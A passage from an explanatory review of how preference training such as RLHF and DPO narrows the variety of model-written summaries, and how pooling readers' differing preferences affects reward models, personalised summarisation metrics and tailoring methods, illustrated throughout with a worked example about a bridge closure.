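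The evidence from summaries is weaker. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 of Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons and counted how often each of five pretrained models gave the preferred summary a higher probability than the other. The figures ranged from 51.6 to 56.4 per cent, and the lowest is too close to 50 to rule out chance. On three other preference datasets, the figures were between 56 and 62 per cent. The test did not control for quality, so it cannot show that typicality itself swayed the labellers.

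Still, a weak bias could matter. The 52.5 per cent preference for A in the bridge example is within the range found on Reddit, and it was enough to take A to 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments cover poems, stories, jokes, simulated dialogue and open-ended questions, where people often value originality, so the results may not apply to summarisation.

### Can narrowing happen with perfect judgments?

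*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem comes from the training objective, not the data, and would arise even if the reward model represented people's preferences exactly.

Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one response to another. A policy that maximises reward without any penalty will always write the more popular one. A KL penalty prevents this, but brings in the starting model's habits. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds between two outputs after training are

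$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \times \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)}.$$

If people are evenly split between A and B, training therefore leaves A twice as common as B. In the extreme case, the starting model gives one output nearly all the probability, and people's preference for the other has no effect. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

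They sampled pairs of responses from the starting models in their experiments and compared the two probabilities. One response was usually overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. Length may be part of the reason, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each word had an average probability of 0.7, a 12-word summary such as A would be more than eight times as likely as an 18-word one such as B. However, a model can give two texts very different probabilities and still write many kinds of text, so these gaps do not by themselves show that its outputs lack variety.

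Xiao and colleagues want a policy's odds of producing one output rather than another to match the odds that people prefer it. This goal is debatable for summaries, because if people preferred A to the false summary D by 95 to 5, the policy would write D once for every nineteen times it wrote A. Favouring the majority removes errors when people disagree because some of them made a mistake, but it removes variety when they disagree because both summaries are good. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about noisy data, where a policy that favours the majority acts like a vote.

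The typicality and objective explanations are compatible. A slight preference for typical text creates a small gap in reward, and a low $\beta$ turns that into a large gap in probability. For summaries, this amplification follows from the mathematics, but the cause of the reward gaps is much less certain.

### Training for quality and variety together

Sun and colleagues added a curiosity reward to reinforcement learning. As the policy writes, a small network predicts how the next token will change another model's internal representation of the text. A large prediction error means the text is unfamiliar, and the policy receives a bonus if the token was not its most probable choice. The network learns during training, so the bonus for any particular novelty shrinks as the policy repeats it.

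The table gives their results on Reddit TL;DR. A higher share of distinct word sequences and a lower similarity in meaning both indicate more variety.

| Model | Distinct sequences: SFT | RL | RL with curiosity | Similarity in meaning: SFT | RL | RL with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40% | 21% | 28% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | 36% | 12% | 14% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
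| Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 17% | 24% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 23% | 29% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Curiosity training recovered 8 to 51 per cent of the distinct sequences lost in reinforcement learning, but only 6 to 18 per cent of the lost variety in meaning. Much of the gain therefore seems to be in wording. Alternating between "closes" and "shuts" doesn't help a bus passenger who needs summary B. When GPT-4 compared sets of summaries for 50 posts, it picked the curiosity-trained model's set as the more varied one 46 to 58 per cent of the time.

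The average reward stayed the same or rose slightly. But the reward model used to measure quality was also the one used in training, so its scores would not reveal any fault the policy had learned from it.

Slocum and colleagues changed the objective instead. The KL penalty does two jobs at once, since it rewards the policy for being varied and for writing what the starting model would write. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. With $\lambda$ as the weight on variety and $\beta$ as the weight on closeness to the starting model, the best policy is

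$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\beta/\lambda}\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\beta$ gives the ordinary solution. For the bridge item with $\beta$ at 0.05, doubling $\lambda$ to 0.1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 90, 6 and 4 per cent to 68, 18 and 14 per cent. D stays at practically zero because its reward is so much lower. The method flattens the probabilities of whole summaries but keeps their order, so the best summary remains the most likely.

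Raising the sampling temperature is the usual way to get more varied text, but it flattens the probabilities for each token separately. In the bridge summaries, this would make "months" more likely after "eight", whatever the rest of the summary said. Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO model on two-sentence stories, and at a temperature of 1.4 it began to produce non-words. In experiments on chat, their own method balanced variety and quality better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures, but they did not test it on summaries.

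Xiao and colleagues removed the starting model from the penalty, leaving only a reward for variety. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the rewards behind the opening table, the best policy would write A 35 per cent of the time, B and C 32 per cent each, and D 2 per cent. This works with four possible summaries, but a language model can produce far more texts than that. Most are nonsense that the reward model never learned to score, and one small language model trained this way stopped writing natural sentences.

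They therefore applied the new penalty only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. On dialogue data, this brought two models 29 and 41 per cent closer to the reward model's preferences, as measured by KL divergence. This doesn't measure the quality of their responses.

### Asking for several summaries at once

A user can get more variety without any retraining by asking for several outputs in one reply. Each new output then follows the earlier ones, so the model can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues compared separate requests with a request for a list of five, and with verbalized sampling, which also asks the model to state a probability for each output. Their score for variety in meaning runs from 0 to 100:

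| Task | Separate requests | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The list alone provided most of the gain, and nearly all of it for jokes. Larger models benefited more. The quality of individual outputs sometimes fell slightly, especially in smaller models.

The results also suggest that a model can still produce some variety after preference training, even when its usual outputs show less of it. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. When they asked for one poem at a time, variety was 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 throughout, compared with 45.4 for the pretrained model.

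An editor could use a list request to get three summaries of the bridge item and choose between A, B and C. With Zhang and colleagues' prompts, the editor can also ask for outputs below a given probability, which increases variety further. This is riskier for summaries, because the least likely summary of the bridge item is the false one.

### When does a narrower range matter?

A reader usually needs only one good summary. If A, B and C would serve that reader equally well, a model that always writes A is as useful as one that varies among them, and safer than one that occasionally writes D. Many programs already pick the most probable token at every step, so the reader would have received A even from the more varied starting model.

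Variety matters more when a program chooses among several outputs. If a bus passenger's program samples four summaries and keeps the most relevant, the passenger has a 68 per cent chance of seeing B when the model produces each summary as often as the human writers do. The chance falls to 22 per cent if training has raised A's share to 90 per cent. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be preferable for this kind of sampling.

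Slocum and colleagues found a similar trade-off in mathematics. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the model's most common approach usually worked. On hard school problems, with 128 attempts each, their more varied model solved 10 per cent more, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts.

Further preference training also needs variety. If two samples of the bridge summary are the same 82 per cent of the time, a labeller will have nothing to compare in most pairs.

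The loss of variety also matters more when one model summarises the same news for a whole town. If everyone receives summary A, they may all have a good summary, but none of them will learn from it that the buses are diverting. A single preferred summary cannot serve all readers when they need different facts.

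## What happens when readers want different summaries?

A bus passenger who prefers B to C and a shopkeeper who prefers C to B can both be right, so better training for labellers will not make them agree. A reward model that learns from both, without knowing who made which choice, must score each summary the same way for both readers, so it cannot match both preferences. How much this matters depends on how much readers' needs differ.

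### How far readers' needs differ

For *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2022), ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke surveyed 82 students at Dutch universities about summaries they had used for studying or could imagine using. Most wanted headings, diagrams or other formatting, whereas research systems mostly produce plain running text. They also expected the summary's readers to know the subject well already. Students who described a summary they had used usually remembered one that just gave information, while those who imagined one more often wanted it to criticise the material or relate several sources to each other. One student said of a classmate's notes, "I might have focussed more on some parts and less on others." The survey records what students think they want, which may differ from what they would choose or learn from.

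In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to summaries of different complexity. They prepared three summaries for each of ten research papers that had been popular on Reddit's science forum. The most complex summary consisted of sentences from the paper, about 480 words in total, and the other two were for less expert readers. In each of three experiments, about 200 people read one summary at each level of complexity, rated each one from 1 to 5, and rated their own familiarity with the topic.

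The table describes the simplest version in each experiment. The last column shows how much easier that version was to read than the most complex one, according to the people who knew least about the topic.

| Writer of the simplest version | Average length | Information kept | Gain in ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional science writer | 359 words | 48% | 1.49 points |
| GPT-3 | 259 words | 42% | 1.64 points |
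| GPT-3.5, with instructions to explain every detail | 1,005 words | 98% | 0.36 points |

Readers who knew the topic well gave all three versions similar ratings. The first two simple versions left out more than half of the information without benefiting these readers. However, few participants in the first experiment knew much about what they read. Only 26 of the 597 familiarity ratings were as high as 4, and none was 5.

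Readers differ in their interests as well as their expertise. For *PersonalSum*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,099 summaries of 441 Norwegian news articles from 39 people, whom they asked to follow their own interests and mark the sentences they used. When each article was divided into fifths, 353 of the 389 articles with more than one summary had summaries that drew on different fifths. For the other 36, the summaries drew on the same fifths but used different sentences. GPT-4's summaries drew heavily on the opening of the article, while people's summaries drew fairly evenly on all of it.

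People with identical instructions also choose different content, so these figures do not measure how much of the variation comes from lasting interests. If such interests were strong and easy to detect, a person's earlier summaries should help a model predict the next one. Adding those summaries to the prompt improved the results only slightly.

### Scores that leave out the reader

A score that depends only on the text and the summary must be the same for every reader. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such scores match individual readers' choices. Twenty people, including researchers, nurses and students, asked 140 questions that arose from their own work. For each question, a program found ten abstracts of research papers, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each summarised them twice, once with a prompt that described the reader's role and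 expertise and once without that description. The reader then chose among the four summaries in a knockout tournament, which gave 420 comparisons in total.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when two judges disagree more than chance would predict. Alphas between the readers' choices and traditional scores, such as ROUGE and BERTScore, ranged from −0.03 to 0.17. For scores from language models acting as judges, the range was −0.18 to 0.16. Scores that used the reader's description did no better, at −0.15 to −0.09.

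This was a hard test for some of the scores. The study had no reference summaries for ROUGE, so it used the titles of the ten papers instead. The two judges were Llama 3.3 70B and Prometheus, a seven-billion-parameter model, and both are far weaker than today's best models. Llama was also judging its own summaries against DeepSeek's, which readers strongly preferred. The results are good evidence against using these two judges, but a stronger one might do better.

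Another approach is to score the summarising model by how much it adapts to its readers. Vansh, Rank and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, give the example of Bob, who follows the fighting in a war, and Alice, who follows its effects on civilians. A summary that covers both topics could score well against each reader's preferences, but each would have to read through material meant for the other.

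Their measure, EGISES, compares two distances for each pair of readers. Let $d_u$ be the distance between the summaries that the two readers want, and $d_s$ the distance between the summaries that the model writes for them. Without the weights in the full formula, the measure is

$$\text{EGISES} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{\min(d_u, d_s)}{\max(d_u, d_s)}.$$

The best possible score is 0, when the model's summaries differ exactly as much as the readers' wishes do. The worst is 1.

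Suppose the passenger wants B and the shopkeeper wants C. If the distance between two summaries is 1 minus their ROUGE-1 F1 score, B and C are 0.80 apart, and four possible models would score as follows:

| Passenger gets | Shopkeeper gets | Distance between them | EGISES |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 1 |
| B | A | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| B | C | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | B | 0.80 | 0 |

The model in the last row gives each reader the other's summary and still gets a perfect score. Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on EGISES, object to EGISES for this reason in *PerSEval*. They argue that it measures responsiveness, which is necessary for personalisation but not sufficient.

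PerSEval introduces a measure of the same name, which multiplies a model's responsiveness (1 minus EGISES) by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor falls if even the model's best summary of a text is far from what its reader wanted, or if the model serves some readers much worse than others. High accuracy therefore cannot make up for a lack of responsiveness. PerSEval scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human judgments.

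Both teams tested the same ten models on PENS, a set of news articles for which readers had written the headlines they would prefer, about four per article. Five of the models were built to personalise headlines using a reader's click history. The best of these had an EGISES of 0.90, close to the worst possible score, while the best general-purpose model scored 0.43. But the general-purpose models had an unfair advantage. The researchers inserted each reader's preferred headline into the article as its title, so a model could do well just by copying it. The poor scores of the purpose-built models are more informative, because they suggest these models wrote similar headlines for everyone.

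These measures also bring back the problem of the single reference, because each reader supplies only one headline.

### Is disagreement noise or taste?

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. These rates alone cannot show whether people disagreed because they wanted different things or because they made mistakes.

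Suppose everyone has the same standards, but each person picks the better summary only 83 per cent of the time. Two people then agree with a probability of

$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 = 0.72.$$

Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 83 per cent of people prefer one summary and 17 per cent prefer the other. Two people chosen at random would again agree 72 per cent of the time. A majority vote doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in both, the majority view of three people would match a fourth person's choice 78 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, which fits either explanation.

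Asking the same person twice would help distinguish careless mistakes from firm preferences, which are more likely to recur. When the researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent. This suggests that most of their disagreements came from overlooking or misreading something, although colleagues may also give way to one another. Agreement also varied with the summaries, from about 80 per cent when the researchers compared a supervised model's summary with the reference to about 65 per cent when they compared two samples from one preference-trained policy, which were presumably closer in quality.

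Taste probably plays a larger part among readers in general than it did in this study. Stiennon and colleagues trained and selected labellers in a way that favoured people who shared the researchers' standards, and the labellers judged each summary for a general reader who could not see the post. The people who use the model would still have the differences in taste that this process removed.

### What happens when everyone's choices are pooled

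Suppose 60 per cent of readers always prefer B to C, and 40 per cent always prefer C to B. If the data do not record who made each choice, the reward model learns only that B wins 60 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when B's reward is higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of B against C by $1.5^{1/0.05} = 1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. The starting model wrote B 25 per cent of the time and C 15 per cent, so the new policy writes B about 5,500 times for every C, even though four readers in ten prefer C.

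When readers want different summaries, the resulting gap in reward reflects a real disagreement, unlike the tiny gaps that can also reduce output diversity. Collecting more comparisons would only confirm it.

A more varied model would not solve the problem. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy would write B 71 per cent of the time and C 29 per cent, counting only those two. But which one it wrote would not depend on the reader, so only 54 per cent of readers would get the one they prefer, compared with 60 per cent if it always wrote B.

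In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

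To see what that means for the bridge item, divide the readers into three groups:

| Group | Share of readers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30% | A | B | C |
| Bus passengers | 30% | B | A | C |
| Shopkeepers | 40% | C | A | B |

As before, 60 per cent prefer B to C. A beats B 70 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.65. B scores 0.45 and C scores 0.40. C comes last even though it is the favourite of the shopkeepers, the largest group. If the whole town must share one summary, A is still a reasonable compromise, because it is nobody's last choice.

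Pooling does more harm when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the advice for most users, but others may never learn how they could afford college.

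Choices between two options do not show how much each person cares. Suppose B is worth one point more than C to each of the 60 per cent who prefer it, and C is worth five points more than B to each of the others. On average, readers would gain more from C. But they would make the same choices if the difference were only one point for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences can be dangerous when a small group has extreme ones.

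Their partial remedy is to train the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each option. A wide range suggests that people judge the option differently. They tested this on chatbot answers that some labellers had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two sets of judgments, the text of the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 per cent when the sets were kept apart. The method could therefore detect the conflict without data on which instructions each labeller had followed.

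The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of each answer's range. On prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 13 per cent of cases, down from 25 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. They did not test the method on summaries. For the bridge item, it would probably favour A, since readers' opinions of B and C are more divided. A developer could use the method to see that readers disagree about C, but not to find out that the shopkeepers are the ones who want it.

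### Telling the model who is reading

If the program knows who the reader is, the simplest remedy is to describe the reader in the prompt, for example by asking for a summary for someone who travels by bus. Cachola and colleagues tested this. In the final round of their tournaments, readers chose a summary written with their own description in the prompt 63 per cent of the time. In the two sets of first-round matches, they did so 47 and 62 per cent of the time.

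These figures mix the effect of the description with differences between the two models, so the researchers fitted a regression to separate them. They estimated a 65 per cent chance that DeepSeek's personalised summary would beat its generic one, with a margin of error that reached almost to 50. The same regression implies a chance of about 58 per cent for Llama. The researchers concluded that Llama was worse at using the description, but with only 248 relevant comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

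Developers can also specify the reader when they collect comparisons. Ter Hoeve and colleagues suggest evaluation questions that state both the purpose and the feature to be judged, such as which of two summaries has the more useful style for replacing a textbook chapter before an exam. Developers could similarly ask labellers whether B or C would be more useful to a bus passenger. Most labellers would presumably choose B, or C if the question named a shopkeeper instead.

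For this to help in training, the reward model and the policy both need the reader's description as input. The reward model can then learn a large gap in favour of B for passengers and an equally large one in favour of C for shopkeepers. A low $\beta$ would no longer be a problem, because it would remove C only from the summaries that passengers get. But the labellers would have to guess what somebody else needs, and Cachola and colleagues' model judges did badly at the same kind of guess.

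A reward model can instead learn from each reader's own choices. If $u$ stands for the reader, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, u, y_1) - r(x, u, y_2)\bigr).$$

If the reward model is told who the reader is, one reader's choices no longer cancel out another's. But each reader may supply very little data. If Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons had come from 10,000 readers, each would have supplied only six or seven on average. The reward model would have to infer the rest of a reader's preferences from readers who made similar choices, and it would have no data on a new reader. Even the PENS models, which were built to personalise headlines and had click histories to learn from, produced headlines that hardly varied from reader to reader.

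### Protecting the group that does worst

Sometimes everyone has to read the same summary, for instance on a notice at a bus stop. A developer could then train a separate reward model for each group and choose the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_g(x, y)],$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$. Suppose passengers value B at 1 and C at 0, shopkeepers value C at 1 and B at 0, and both groups value A at 0.55. If 60 per cent of readers are passengers, B has the highest average reward, at 0.60, but gives the shopkeepers nothing. The rule that protects the worst-off group chooses A, which gives both groups 0.55. Alternating evenly between B and C would give each group only 0.50.

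The rule depends on comparing rewards between groups, which is hard to justify. A Bradley-Terry reward reflects how consistently a group's members choose one summary over another, not how much they benefit from it. If the shopkeepers all agreed and the passengers often made mistakes, the shopkeepers would appear to have stronger preferences. The rule also ignores group size, so a very small group could determine what everyone reads. The result can also depend on which groups somebody decides to count.

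### Learning from each reader's reactions

A program can also start with no information about a reader and learn from their reactions. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, built a system of this kind for summaries of product reviews on Amazon. It works in five steps:

1. Before anyone uses the system, a program sorts the sentences in the reviews into ten themes according to their meaning.
2. The system keeps a weight for each theme to represent how much a given reader cares about it. The weights add up to 1 and are normally equal at the start.
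3. For each product, it selects sentences on the themes with high weights, avoiding sentences that repeat one another.
4. A language model rewrites the selected sentences as a summary.
5. The reader rates the summary from 0 to 1, and the system updates the weights.

In the last step, the system first subtracts the reader's usual rating, which leaves a difference $\tilde f$. If $w_k$ is the weight of theme $k$ and $z_k$ is that theme's share of the selected sentences, the new weight is

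$$w_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_k \, e^{\eta \tilde f z_k}}{\sum_j w_j \, e^{\eta \tilde f z_j}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose there are just two themes, buses and trade, with weights of 0.5 each. A summary that is entirely about buses gets a rating 0.3 higher than usual. With $\eta$ at 1, the weight for buses rises to 0.57 and the weight for trade falls to 0.43. The system also prevents any weight from falling to zero.

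The method works without fine-tuning the language model. If the system always chose the sentences that seemed best so far, an early mistake could persist, because the reader would rarely see anything else. The method therefore adds some randomness to the choice of sentences. In a simulation where the reader's interests shifted from one theme to another, the system adapted better with this randomness than without it.

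Simulated readers provide most of the evidence that the system learns. In one test, Roy and colleagues trained it for 100 rounds on each of ten simulated readers and then tried it on 50 new products. The sentences it selected scored 0.74 for how well they matched the readers' interests, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.51 for a selection that gave every theme equal weight. The simulated ratings depended on the same ten themes that the system used, which made learning easier.

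The gains were much smaller when the ratings came from other sources. With ratings based on a separate part of one real user's history, learning raised the average rating by less than 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1. That user's starting profile was already very accurate, which left little to learn. When a language model played the reader, the gain was 0.022, with an uncertainty range of 0.002 to 0.049.

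In a separate study, 61 people compared summaries of film and television reviews with a particular viewing situation in mind. They found the summary tailored to that situation more useful than a generic one in 70 per cent of 259 comparisons. This supports tailoring but does not test learning from reactions, because these people's reactions did not change later summaries.

### The case against tailoring

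Each extra version of a summary could contain an error. In August and colleagues' second experiment, 14 of the 120 titles and sections that GPT-3 wrote contained incorrect information. If these errors were spread at random, about half of the complete six-part summaries would have had at least one. One of the researchers found and replaced the incorrect passages before participants read them. GPT-3.5 made no factual errors in the third experiment, so GPT-3's error rate is a poor guide to current models. But an editor can check one summary of the bridge item much more easily than a different one for every reader. And if a shopkeeper gets a false summary that nobody else has seen, no other reader can notice the mistake.

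Tailoring can also remove things that readers need. August and colleagues divided each summary into five sections, which readers had to click to open. In the first two experiments, the readers most familiar with the topic skipped 0.7 to 0.9 more sections of the simplest version than of the most complex one. People skipped the section on the study's limitations most often, but it made up 25 per cent of all skipped sections, compared with 20 per cent under an even spread, so they were not avoiding limitations in particular. August and colleagues also cite earlier research in which simplified summaries made people overconfident about how much they understood.

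A system that selects facts to match a reader's interests can give a one-sided picture even if every sentence is true. With PREFER's update rule, a shopper who likes summaries about price will see more about price and less about everything else, possibly including safety. The shopper cannot mark a summary down for omitting a problem they have never heard of. Similarly, a shopkeeper who always receives C may be satisfied with it and never learn that staff who commute by bus will have a longer journey.

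Giving everyone a fuller summary avoids some of these problems. The bridge item is short enough for one sentence to cover the closure, the buses and the shops. But a summary of a long report that covered every reader's interests would be too long to be much use to any of them.

August and colleagues recommend the simplest language only for readers who know very little about a topic, and more detail for everyone else. They also suggest a control that lets readers switch between versions. A reader who started with C could then open B and find out about the buses, without the program having to predict that they needed that information.
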